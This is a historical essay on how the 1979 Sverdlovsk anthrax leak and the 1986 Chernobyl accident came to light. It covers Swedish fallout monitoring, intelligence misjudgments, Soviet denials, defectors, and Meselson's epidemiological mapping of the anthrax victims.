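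Meselson, who had arranged the visit, found the account plausible and called for a review of the American position. He has since complained that people mistook his report of what the Russians told him for his own belief. Three months before the tour, the U.S. Embassy in Moscow did record him as calling the Soviet explanation plausible but saying that whether it was truthful was another question. He went further in his published article, writing that more Soviet openness might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

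Major General David Einsel (1988) raised several objections to the Soviet story in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a secret memo to the CIA's deputy director, though he agreed that the story was plausible. The whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year, but this outbreak had 79 in one city. He thought the cases among adult men and the single cases in households suggested an accident at work more than a bad batch of meat. He also suspected that the tour was meant to discredit the American charges. His objections were good, but the memo stayed secret, as did the intelligence he thought pointed to an airborne accident. The scientists in the audience could compare the Soviet story only with what their own government had published.

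### What the intelligence agencies got wrong

By March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* had correctly attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military site. It also reported a "high probability" that the site still had an active germ weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident involved germ warfare stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production. Defectors later described a weapons program even larger than American officials had alleged.

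Many of the details were wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public pamphlet of 1986, which Einsel attached to his memo, described an explosion, hundreds of deaths within ten days and perhaps 1,000 or more cases. Later inquiries found no explosion. Wampler and Blanton put the toll at 68 deaths or more, so the first émigré's figure of 40 to 60 was the most accurate early one. Larger rumors soon displaced it, and an Air Force summary from about September 1980 gave a range of 200 to 2,000.

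The inflated toll also distorted the legal argument. The committee reasoned that so many deaths required more anthrax than any peaceful purpose could justify. A 1981 army paper used the number of dead to estimate a release of tens of kilograms, and the 1986 pamphlet gave a maximum of 10 kilograms. If fewer people died, the release could have been far smaller, which weakened one of the main reasons for calling the laboratory illegal, although it was in fact illegal.

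The analysts also read too much into Soviet secrecy. The authorities had told the city what the disease was, and a Sverdlovsk evening newspaper had published three articles about anthrax in April 1979. From abroad, the analysts apparently missed this. The committee contrasted the "official silence" with the usual announcements of epidemics, and a CIA memo counted concealment of the disease as evidence of a weapons accident.

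### Why nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to visit a suspected site. Article V required members to consult one another and cooperate when a problem arose. If that failed, the only further step was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials studied the legal case for a formal charge in about 1982 but never filed one.

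On 28 March 1980 the State Department rejected the meat story and proposed confidential talks between American and Soviet medical and veterinary specialists. By August it was dissatisfied with the Soviet replies and had turned to the British instead. American diplomats had heard in April that Moscow might invite the World Health Organization to investigate, but they suspected that its terms would keep foreign specialists out of Sverdlovsk, which was officially a restricted military area.

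Private scientists also failed to get access. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists Meselson's requests to visit the city, starting with a letter to a Soviet science official in July 1983. The official had been encouraging when they met in Geneva, and a senior CIA official gave Meselson the base's coordinates so that his hosts could not take him to a chocolate factory instead. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet official wrote that it was not a good time. Meselson was refused again in May 1986, and that August he was invited only to Moscow.

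At the convention's review conference in September 1986, members agreed to declare certain biological facilities each year. The first Soviet list, in October 1987, included a military microbiology institute with a branch in Sverdlovsk. According to Meselson, Moscow declared that the branch studied how diseases spread but held no germs. The list gave a street address, and in July 1988 the State Department's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988) instructed the embassy to ask for a map and find out whether the branch was at Compound 19. It also told the embassy to complain that private American scientists were learning more about the outbreak than their government was.

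Because an American diplomat delivered the questions in an informal paper rather than a diplomatic note, a Soviet official asked whether the request was "official," the U.S. Embassy in Moscow reported. The embassy's *Soviets Provide More Info on Sverdlovsk* (1988) records the reply on 11 August, when the foreign ministry handed over a 21-page paper by the same doctors and some information on the branch's location. The ministry said it had no obligation to provide any of this. In return, it asked for more information about American laboratories working under defense contracts, and it pointed out that the American declaration had been two months late.

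Meselson kept asking. He recalls that a health ministry official once replied that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself "to save you the trouble" and had found nothing there. Meselson also wrote to the general in charge of Compound 19, asking to meet his scientists, but the general answered that they were away.

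## How Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl, April 1986

Foreigners argued for years about Sverdlovsk without any samples to test. But in April 1986, radioactive dust from the Chernobyl nuclear power station in northern Ukraine blew across the Baltic Sea to Sweden. Swedish scientists traced the dust to the western Soviet Union within about six hours of their first alarm, and Moscow admitted about six hours later that there had been an accident.

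The reactor exploded at 01:23 on Saturday 26 April by the plant's clocks. That was 23:23 on Friday in Sweden, which was two hours behind Moscow and Ukraine and one hour behind Finland. (All the times that follow are Swedish.)

### Readings that nobody acted on

*The Chernobyl accident* (Persson, Rodhe and De Geer, 1986) reports that the wind carried the first cloud northwest and then north over the Baltic. The fullest account of the next two days is the 2006 anniversary issue of *Strålskyddsnytt*, the magazine of the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection (SSI), with articles by people who were on duty. The cloud reached the islands of Öland and Gotland at about six on Sunday morning and spread over the mainland during a fine spring day. Several instruments responded to it long before anyone sounded an alarm.

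| Instrument | First sign of fallout | What happened to the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation station on southern Öland | Sunday, from about 06:00 | A pen recorded the rise on a paper chart that staff changed once a week |
| Finnish research station | Sunday, 14:50 | Staff blamed a faulty instrument |
| Finnish military station at Kajaani | Sunday, after 19:40 | Officials put it down to melting snow |
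| Air filter in Stockholm | Over the weekend | The filter lay in a laboratory until after noon on Monday |
| Gate monitors at the Forsmark power station | Monday, soon after 07:00 | Staff investigated at once |

*The Chernobyl Accident and the Reactions of Finnish Authorities* (Sipponen, 1988) reports the Finnish readings. Kajaani's was at least five times the normal level, but nearby stations showed no rise, and melting snow often caused random jumps in spring. The earlier reading was probably genuine, although it went off the instrument's scale, which looks like a fault. Calculations cited in *Deposition of 125Sb, 106Ru, 144Ce, 134Cs and 137Cs in Finland* (Paatero, Kulmala and colleagues, 2007) indicate that air from Chernobyl reached southwestern Finland between 14:00 and 17:00 that day.

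### The shoes at Forsmark

Forsmark is a nuclear power station on the coast north of Stockholm, with three reactors. Soon after seven on Monday morning, Clifford Robinson, a chemist there, set off a radiation monitor as he left a changing room. The contamination was on his shoes, which he had never worn in the controlled part of the plant. The monitor seemed to be broken until a second one went off, along with those at the neighboring reactor.

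Even official accounts disagree about whether workers were arriving or leaving when the alarm sounded. SSI's report *Chernobyl* (1986), published that August, describes employees leaving the plant. Snihs's *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (1986), a talk given that autumn by an SSI official, describes workers arriving. The confusion may have arisen because Robinson had come in from outdoors but was on his way out of the changing room. Accounts also differ on the time. Greenwald's *Time* article *Deadly Meltdown* (1986) puts the alarm at nine. Seven in Sweden was nine in Moscow, so someone may have converted the time without saying so.

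Staff found nothing unusual inside the reactor buildings or in the air leaving the chimneys, but the ground outside was contaminated. They still suspected their own plant, where reactor 3 had some damaged fuel. Although Forsmark had had a false alarm on 6 March, the managers raised the alert level at 09:30 as a precaution and notified the authorities at about 10:00. At 10:30 the local radio station told listeners to stay indoors.

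At eleven, loudspeakers ordered everyone out except essential staff. About 800 people went to a decontamination station ten kilometers away, and some later had to go home in plastic shoe covers. According to Kyiv Post, Karl Erik Sandstedt, who ran the plant, admitted on the radio that "we don't know how the radioactivity could have come out". Managers prepared to shut down reactor 3 and had oil-fired power stations readied to replace its electricity. Lars Wahlström, the head of radiation protection, recalled that his staff had even gone inside the chimney to check, according to a timeline kept by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear power.

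### Tracing the source

Wahlström began telephoning other sites at about 11:30. Studsvik, a nuclear research center about 200 kilometers down the coast, was holding a crisis meeting of its own. Its managers told him, "We think it's coming from one of our laboratories." Two sites so far apart were unlikely to have had separate accidents on the same morning. Oskarshamn, a power station farther south, also had high readings, as did Finland.

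At midday, five employees of Sweden's nuclear power inspectorate met to find the cause of the contamination at Forsmark. They had an hour. One of them, Frigyes Reisch, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that other Swedish plants were farther west and less contaminated, which suggested that an easterly wind had brought the contamination.

Another clue, according to Kyiv Post, was rainwater in a boat two or three kilometers from Forsmark, which supposedly contained more iodine than the entire reactor. This can't be literally true, since a working reactor contains an enormous amount of radioactive iodine. The comparison may have been with the reactor's cooling water.

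#### A power reactor, not a bomb or a ship

The National Defence Research Institute (FOA) had seven stations around the country where large fans drew air through filters to catch debris from nuclear weapons tests. FOA heard about Forsmark at 12:15. Ingemar Vintersved, who had collected the weekend's Stockholm filter that morning, put it in a detector that identifies radionuclides by their gamma rays. Within about a minute he saw more fission products than he had ever seen.

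Fission products can come from a bomb or a reactor, so the laboratory looked for cesium-134. Fission makes almost none of it directly. It forms when ordinary cesium left over from fission absorbs a neutron. This takes months in a reactor, and a bomb explosion ends too quickly for it to happen. The filter contained cesium-134, so the source was a reactor.

The ratio of cesium-134 to cesium-137 also gives a rough measure of how long the fuel had been in use. Cesium-137 builds up in proportion to the energy the fuel has produced, while cesium-134 builds up roughly with the square of that energy, because forming it takes a fission product and then another neutron. The ratio therefore rises roughly in proportion to use. On a filter exposed near Stockholm from 28 to 30 April, the activity ratio was 0.49. Paatero and colleagues later found an average of 0.53 in Finland and calculated that each tonne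 of uranium had produced 13 gigawatt-days of heat. Operators making plutonium for bombs normally remove the fuel much sooner, because long use spoils the plutonium for weapons. The fallout was thus evidence that the reactor had been run for electricity.

One possible source was a ship's reactor. Reisch recalled that the laboratory found no trace of cobalt, which meant the damaged fuel had not been encased in stainless steel. That made a ship less likely but did not rule one out, since some ships use fuel with a zirconium casing. FOA also considered a reactor-powered satellite falling back to Earth, and that afternoon aircraft sampled the air up to 12 kilometers, partly to exclude this.

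Forsmark's analysts found that the radioactive mixture on the ground resembled a reactor release 10 to 48 hours old. The release was actually closer to 60 hours old.

#### Ignalina or Chernobyl

The Swedish weather service already sent FOA back-trajectories every morning. Monday's showed that the air over Stockholm had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which excluded every Swedish reactor. At about 13:00 FOA gave SSI a list of candidates: Ignalina in Lithuania, Rovno and Chernobyl in Ukraine, and Kursk and Novovoronezh in Russia.

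*Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, says suspicion fell first on Ignalina, which was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl. This was a sensible guess because the trajectories fitted both plants. The cloud's estimated age did too, since it had taken only about 31 hours to travel from Chernobyl to Gotland. *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, by Sweden's geological survey (SGU), says the calculations pointed to either Ignalina or Chernobyl.

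Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the weather service, heard the news at lunchtime and ran a trajectory model of his own without telling his superiors. It pointed to the southwestern Soviet Union. He couldn't reach the radiation institute by phone because so many people were calling, so he sent a fax.

During the afternoon the air force flew filters over the Baltic at 300 meters, close to Soviet territory. The samples were less radioactive toward the south, and FOA concluded that Gotland had been only lightly affected. A reconstruction ten years later showed that the middle of the cloud had probably been over southern Gotland, beyond the end of the flight route. Readings from the island's permanent radiation station could have revealed the mistake, but staff had taken the station down during a move and never put it back because there were plans to close the network. Meanwhile, an official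 on Gotland had reported a thousandfold increase in radiation, based on a military instrument unsuited to low levels. A helicopter crew that went to check found levels about the same as in Stockholm.

### Why a gate monitor raised the alarm first

FOA's filters were far more sensitive than a gate monitor but gave results slowly. Staff changed them every two or three days and posted them to Stockholm from the other stations. The laboratory then normally waited a few hours for natural radioactivity from radon gas to decay. A few days' delay rarely mattered for monitoring weapons tests.

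The radiation institute's 25 stations, built to follow fallout from the same tests, recorded continuously, but only three sent in their data automatically. Someone had to telephone the others for a reading. One of the automatic stations, at Erken, showed a rise from 117 to 154 nanosieverts an hour between Sunday and Monday. Rain can cause an increase of that size by washing natural radioactivity out of the air, so the reading would not necessarily have alarmed anyone.

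Forsmark had installed gate monitors to stop its own radioactivity from leaving on people's clothes, and its staff treated every alarm as possibly their own fault. The monitors detected contamination within seconds, and the result was hard to ignore. Workers had walked over contaminated ground, so their shoes carried fallout straight to the detector.

The gate monitors probably brought the discovery forward by hours rather than days. Studsvik had found contamination on its own staff, the Finnish authorities had realized by about 12:30 that their readings were not random, and Vintersved was due to measure the Stockholm filter that day anyway. The monitors also could not show where the material came from, and for most of the morning they led people to search the wrong power station. FOA identified a reactor accident and named five possible sites about 45 minutes after hearing of the problem.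 It could do this so quickly because the weapons-test network had a filter, a laboratory and wind calculations ready.

### Moscow's denials

The inspectorate immediately informed the IAEA and Sweden's scientific attaché in Moscow. A Swedish diplomat telephoned three Soviet agencies, including the atomic energy committee and the electricity ministry, according to the New York Times report *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. Embassy officials said the Soviet authorities denied knowing of any problem. The embassy asked again that afternoon and got the same answer. Persson began to fear he had made a mistake and caused a political crisis.

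Some of the officials who answered may not have known about the accident, but the leadership did, since on Sunday the authorities had evacuated Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant.

At 19:00 Soviet television broadcast a short statement saying that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that measures were under way to "eliminate the consequences". The statement did not give the accident's date or severity, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* points out. Even so, Christensen's UPI report *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (1986) called the acknowledgment unprecedented.

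It is unclear how far the Swedes forced this admission. The article *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* claims that Moscow gave way only after Sweden threatened to make an official request to the IAEA. But according to Politburo records that came out later, Soviet leaders were discussing what to tell the public that Monday. With a whole town evacuated and a reactor still burning, they could hardly have kept quiet for long. The Swedish questions probably affected the timing of the admission more than the decision to make it.

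The next day, a second statement called the accident a disaster and reported two deaths. Soviet officials had also asked experts in Sweden and West Germany how to put out a nuclear fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. The request suggested that the reactor was still burning, which the first statement had not mentioned.

#### What other governments knew

Poland had measured high radiation on 27 April but did not mention it, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*. Finland published its first bulletin at 15:00 on Monday, saying there was no danger to health. A civil service strike had put its main weather computer out of action, so Finland relied on the Swedish weather service to work out where the radiation came from. Finnish ministries did not ask the Soviet government for more information until Tuesday. Sipponen rejects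 the common claim in the Western press that Finns were afraid to speak about the Soviet Union, and blames the poor flow of information largely on ministers who would not take charge.

There is little public evidence that the United States noticed the accident before Sweden did. The earliest cable listed in a White House file on Chernobyl at the Ronald Reagan Library has a time stamp equivalent to 17:48 on Monday, a little over an hour before the Soviet announcement. Swedish radio had been reporting radiation for seven hours by then, so the cable may just have passed on news from Scandinavia.

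Once the Americans knew where to look, they could follow events without Soviet help. By Tuesday, intelligence sources were describing a meltdown and a reactor still billowing smoke, the Asbury Park Press reported. On 1 May officials said the fire might be out. *Fire in Reactor May Be Out, New U.S. Pictures Indicate* (Gwertzman, 1986) attributed this assessment to new pictures. Britain, which had fewer means of its own, told its embassy to call on the Soviet foreign ministry and demand information, according to a catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl* (2017).

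The pictures could not be used to count casualties. The Soviet figure of two deaths was about right at the time, but Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, told Congress it was "frankly preposterous", and an unconfirmed press report put the toll above 2,000. Roughly thirty people had died by the end of the summer, most of them from radiation sickness.

### What the fallout exposed

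The fallout revealed an accident that the Soviet government was hiding, but not a secret site, since Chernobyl was a civil power station that the government had publicized. By early Monday afternoon the Swedes knew what kind of installation had failed and roughly where, but they learned the plant's name from Moscow.

IAEA safeguards inspectors would not have found the accident, because safeguards do not cover reactor safety. In April 1986, no general treaty in force required a government to warn others about a reactor accident. States adopted one that September.

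### The reactor faults that stayed secret

In its report on the announcement, Tass called Chernobyl the first accident of its kind in the Soviet Union. The government had not yet admitted Kyshtym and had also hidden accidents at power stations with the same type of reactor, the RBMK.

The accident happened during a test of whether a turbine could supply electricity during a power cut. The operators had been running the reactor outside its permitted limits for hours, according to SSI's anniversary issue. Two features of the reactor's design made this far more dangerous than they knew.

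In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, while water carries away heat and absorbs some of the neutrons. If the water boils away, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction speeds up, which boils more water. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it tends to stop the reaction. The RBMK's control rods were a second problem because they had graphite sections hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the power there could rise for a few seconds. On the night of the accident, nearly all the rods were raised when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button.

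Soviet specialists had warnings of both problems. On 30 November 1975 power surged in part of the first RBMK at the Leningrad power station and ruptured a fuel channel. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina, the plant the Swedes would suspect first, measured the effect of the control rods. The chief designers told the other plants that they intended to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but they never did.

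These facts come from a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the IAEA. The panel also found that Chernobyl's operators had not known the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Secrecy had therefore kept the warning from the operators, who most needed it, as well as from foreigners.

#### How the faults came out

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to the IAEA in Vienna. Its openness impressed Western specialists. The delegation admitted that losing water could speed up the reaction, but it put most of the blame on the operators and did not disclose the problem with the control rods. The IAEA's advisory group largely accepted this version in its first report that year. Yet in July a deputy energy minister had told the Politburo that the staff had not known the reactor could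 run out of control in that way.

The Leningrad accident became widely known in 1989, when the nuclear engineer Grigory Medvedev, no relation to Zhores, included it in a list of earlier accidents in a Moscow literary magazine. He put the release at about 1.5 million curies. If he was right, it was nearly as large as the cloud that left the Mayak site in 1957, but it apparently caused no public alarm abroad, even though the power station is on the Gulf of Finland.

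A Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, reported in 1991 that the reactor's design was a main cause of the disaster. The advisory group revised its account in 1992 and published the commission's findings with it. By then some of the faults were already being corrected. Reisch writes that operators switched to more highly enriched fuel, which reduced the reaction's tendency to speed up as water was lost.

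In 2021 Ukraine's security service released KGB files about an earlier accident at Chernobyl, in September 1982, when a fuel channel in reactor 1 ruptured and contaminated land around the plant. The KGB had taken steps at the time to stop rumors from spreading.

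## How the Sverdlovsk outbreak was traced to a military facility, 1989 onward

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that the government passed off as a civilian enterprise. Pasechnik told British intelligence that its real work was on germ weapons. The Irish Times obituary *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that several thousand scientists and technicians worked there on diseases including plague and smallpox. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the effort he revealed was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

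Those agencies had been studying the Sverdlovsk outbreak for ten years by then, but it could lead them only to the laboratory at Compound 19, and not to the supposedly civilian institutes. Compound 19 was a military base that foreign intelligence had known about since the Second World War. It belonged to the defense ministry, which had similar institutes at Kirov and Zagorsk. A chart of the Soviet program by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, shows Biopreparat as a separate branch, with further work under the ministries of health and agriculture.

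A second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, followed in the fall of 1992. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Chas (2022) credits the two men with exposing the program's full extent. Pasechnik mattered more to Western governments because he came first, while the Soviet Union still existed and was denying everything.

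### Keeping up the story in Moscow

Soviet officials realized at once how much Pasechnik could reveal. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal papers on their response. In a memo of 19 December 1989, officials noted persistent questions about Sverdlovsk from abroad and at home. They recorded a decision to keep blaming natural causes, but hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

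In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim that the country had never had biological weapons. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

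Some Soviet diplomats knew very little about the laboratory. Meselson told Statecraft that one of them, Nikita Smidovich, took him onto a porch in Geneva and asked for the latitude and longitude of Compound 19. The foreign ministry had to declare the site, but the defense ministry would not tell it the location. Meselson had once got the coordinates from the CIA, and he gave them to Smidovich.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow privately delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large secret program. That summer, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Long negotiations led to the first British and American visits to Soviet biological sites in January 1991, which left the visitors more suspicious than before.

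Outside governments had a detailed account of the program two and a half years before Moscow admitted to it. The Sverdlovsk leak had raised suspicions and forced Soviet officials to face awkward questions, but inspectors gained access only because of a defector.

### Yeltsin's admission

Russian newspapers began to re-examine the Sverdlovsk outbreak in 1990. They interviewed local doctors who doubted the story about tainted meat, and officers at the military laboratory who said they had been improving a vaccine and knew of no escape. Some journalists also asked what Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, had known in 1979, when he was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region.

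On 27 May 1992 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published an interview in which Yeltsin said that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". Hardly anyone abroad noticed the remark. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992), a senior Russian official had to point it out to a reporter in Washington. Yeltsin had already told the American, British and French leaders in private, and said he hadn't spoken publicly earlier because nobody had asked him.

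He also said he had complained to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who told the defense minister to close the laboratories, but that the military had moved the work elsewhere. Meselson remembers a different version in Yeltsin's memoirs, in which Andropov never got back to Yeltsin. Yeltsin had an obvious interest in showing that he had protested, so this part of his account deserves some caution. The admission itself is easier to believe because it embarrassed both the army and Yeltsin.

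Yeltsin's statement was very short and did not explain how the anthrax had escaped. In September the chairman of his committee on chemical and biological disarmament said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site, and announced a new investigation. After lying about the outbreak for twelve years, the government had given two different answers within four months, with no evidence for either. Two years later, the results of the new investigation had still not appeared.

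### Getting to the city

Meselson was already on his way to Russia when the interview came out and did not know about it. He had spent nine years asking to visit Sverdlovsk, which had by then returned to its old name, Yekaterinburg. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's cable *Visit of Matthew Meselson to Study the Causes and Characteristics* (1992) records that he first approached Alexei Yablokov, Yeltsin's adviser on the environment and health, whom Yeltsin had asked to find the cause of the outbreak. Yablokov saw no point in disturbing "skeletons in the closet", but he later wrote letters of introduction for the team.

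Meselson needed an invitation from someone in the city. The only person he knew of there was a Russian physicist who had worked with Donald Ellis, the American who had lived through the outbreak without hearing of it. When Meselson telephoned Ellis to ask how to reach the physicist, the physicist happened to be visiting, and Ellis handed him the phone. The local university soon sent Meselson an invitation.

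The team worked in the city from 4 to 14 June 1992 and returned in August 1993. It included Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist married to Meselson, and Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in 1979 and helped present the official explanation to American scientists in 1986. People were welcoming at first, but toward the end of the first visit officials canceled appointments, and someone "forcefully" kept the team out of a rural district where it had heard that animals had died. No veterinarian would meet with the team.

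### Finding the victims

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to use whatever information remained to work out who had fallen ill. Their 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, combined six kinds of evidence.

| Source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Government compensation list | Names, birth years and addresses of 68 people who had died |
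| Household interviews | Accounts of 43 people on that list and of 9 survivors |
| Graves in one section of a city cemetery | 61 names that were also on the list, and 5 markers that were illegible or had lost their nameplates |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 autopsies with a diagnosis of anthrax |
| Hospital lists | About 110 patients apparently screened for anthrax, 48 of whom had died |
| Clinical histories | Full records of 5 survivors |

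The compensation list was the most useful. Larisa Mishustina, a member of the Russian parliament, had written to Yeltsin that her constituents deserved higher pensions if the government had caused the epidemic. In 1992 she received a list of the dead compiled from KGB records and passed it on to the team. It contained part of the evidence the KGB had taken away in 1979.

Guillemin went down the list, knocking on doors. She and other women on the team talked to the families while Meselson waited in the car, according to Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*. Only one person, an elderly woman, turned them away. The interviewers mainly wanted to know where each victim had worked and spent the first days of April 1979. They had found 25 families by the end of the first visit, and two local professors continued the interviews after the Americans left.

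Most families already blamed Compound 19. According to the embassy's cable, they were hostile toward the military, and most of the death certificates they produced listed the cause as sepsis, a general term for a severe reaction to infection. Raisa Smirnova, a survivor, told a New York Times reporter in 2021 that she had heard from friends at the compound about secret germ work there. According to the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the KGB made her sign a promise not to discuss her illness for 25 years.

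### What the autopsies showed

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and preserved tissue from the autopsies they performed in 1979. Grinberg did this in secret. All 42 victims had severe damage in the middle of the chest, around the lymph nodes that drain the lungs, which is characteristic of inhaled anthrax.

According to the cable, 39 of the 42 also had intestinal damage. A pathologist on the team told the embassy that the photographs Soviet doctors showed American audiences in 1988 had shown only this damage. The photographs were genuine but misleading. Bacteria that enter through the lungs spread in the blood and can damage the gut, so pictures of the intestines alone can't establish whether the victims had inhaled the bacteria or eaten them.

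The autopsies showed that these people had inhaled anthrax spores, but not where. Spores can also become airborne in a slaughterhouse or a wool mill, so the team needed a map to find the source.

### Where people were by day

Meselson and colleagues gathered details of 77 patients, 55 of them men. Sixty-six of the patients had died. The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients (coincidentally the same number as had died), and most of these lived and worked in the south of the city.

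The nine who did not turned out to be the most informative. Five of them had attended classes for army reservists that April at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. One family had diary notes showing that the classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April and that the men went home every evening. If the reservists caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it during the day, on or after that Monday.

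The team therefore mapped people by where they had probably been during the day that week. It placed reservists and residents of the military bases at the bases, pensioners, night workers, the unemployed and people on vacation at home, and everyone else at work. The map that Meselson showed the embassy in June 1992 had only 12 addresses. On the finished map, 57 of the 66 patients fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south-southeast from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.

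A rough calculation shows how unlikely this would be by chance. Suppose that 50,000 of the city's 1.2 million people spent their days in the strip, which is probably too many. If the cases had been scattered at random across the city, the expected number in the strip would be:

66 × (50,000 ÷ 1,200,000) ≈ 3.

Bad meat would also have produced clusters of cases, because people near the same market would have bought it. They would mostly have taken it home and shared it, so the cases should have matched where people lived at least as well as where they worked. According to the individual records printed with the paper, 57 of the 66 patients spent their days in the strip, but only 42 lived there. Eighteen of the 57 lived elsewhere and came in for work or reservist classes, and three patients who lived in the strip worked outside it.

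The paper's final map shows 60 patients in the strip because it moves those three to their homes. That is a reasonable guess about where they were exposed, but it was made after the pattern was known, so 57 is the fairer number. Of the six who neither lived nor worked in the strip, three, including a truck driver, had jobs that could have taken them there, and a fourth was working temporarily in the district.

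### The sheep and the wind

In 1980 Meselson had found that four villages with sick livestock lay in a straight line. The team had now identified six such villages, all on a continuation of the strip where people had fallen ill. One was Kashino, which Nikiforov had not heard of in 1986. The farthest was Abramovo, a village of about 100 houses 50 kilometers from Compound 19.

The documents on livestock deaths came from Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had done more than anyone to promote the meat story. A report of 25 April 1979 listed seven sheep and a cow in Abramovo that had died of anthrax or been slaughtered with it. The first two sheep were lost on 5 April and the cow on 10 April. The animals had several owners, and the team interviewed the owners of six of the sheep. Nobody in the village had caught the disease.

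The wind records came from the city's airport, which reported conditions every three hours. The line through the human and animal cases required a wind from the north-northwest. Three facts then narrowed down the date:

- The reservists were not at the base before Monday 2 April.
- The first patient fell ill on Wednesday 4 April.
- Between those dates, the wind blew along the line only on the Monday, when it did so from 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening.

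The wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of April, so a second release later in the month is unlikely to have produced cases along the same line. If the reservists were infected in class, their timetable indicates that the anthrax passed over them after about 8:30 that morning.

### Why it was not the meat

According to the Soviet account, feed infected animals, and people then ate the animals. But in the documented cases, the first person fell ill on 4 April, the day before the first animals with a confirmed diagnosis died. Other papers mention a sheep slaughtered in one village on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no record that anyone had diagnosed anthrax in either. Anthrax was common in the region, so one or two earlier animal cases would not be enough to support the Soviet account.

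Meat could have produced the pattern of cases on the map only through a remarkable series of coincidences. The same contaminated batch would have had to reach reservists from other parts of the city, residents of two military bases and workers at a ceramics factory, while also infecting sheep in six villages in line with them. Eating it would also have had to cause the chest damage found in all 42 autopsies.

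The strongest argument for contaminated meat as the source was that patients kept falling ill for six weeks. If everyone was infected on 2 April, the most common incubation period was nine or ten days and the longest about six weeks. Meselson and colleagues pointed to experiments on monkeys in which spores survived in the lungs for many weeks and some animals took up to about 90 days to fall ill. Those experiments had been published in the 1950s and 1960s, so both sides could have consulted them in the 1980s.

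Two details still do not quite fit this explanation. None of the patients was under 24, and the team could only guess at reasons, such as that older people are more susceptible or that few children were in the path of the cloud. The chairman of Yeltsin's committee also objected that there should have been many more cases close to Compound 19. The team could not interview anyone living inside the compound, and did not know exactly where people at either base had been that Monday. This gap in the data does not suggest any other source.

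Local specialists had reached the same conclusion long before. Viktor Romanenko, who worked for the city's epidemiological service in 1979, told the New York Times that the pattern and timing of the cases had immediately ruled out food. He and his colleagues nevertheless spent months confiscating and testing meat. Soviet officials could therefore have followed the *Science* paper's reasoning within weeks of the outbreak, but foreigners did not get the victims' addresses for fifteen years.

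### What the preserved tissue added

Grinberg and Abramova later allowed American laboratories to examine some of the tissue they had saved. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008) used a few genetic markers to place the bacteria in a known family of anthrax. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed nearly the whole genome from the tissue of two victims and compared it with 193 others.

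The strain looked like an ordinary wild one from Russia and showed no sign of genetic engineering. This contradicts a 1998 claim by the Russian environmentalist Lev Fedorov, reported by the Jamestown Foundation, that the agent was a newly engineered organism rather than anthrax.

The genome does little to settle the older dispute, however. A military laboratory could have collected its strain from nature, and a sick sheep could have carried a similar one. The closest known relatives were two strains used in vaccines, which suggests a laboratory source but doesn't prove one. Comparing the victims' bacteria with Compound 19's stocks would be a much better test, but no outsider has been able to do it. The case against the compound therefore still rests on the map of cases, the wind direction and the autopsies. The genome may be more useful in future. Paul Keim, who led the work, told Infection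 Control Today that scientists could now recognize the strain if it appeared again.
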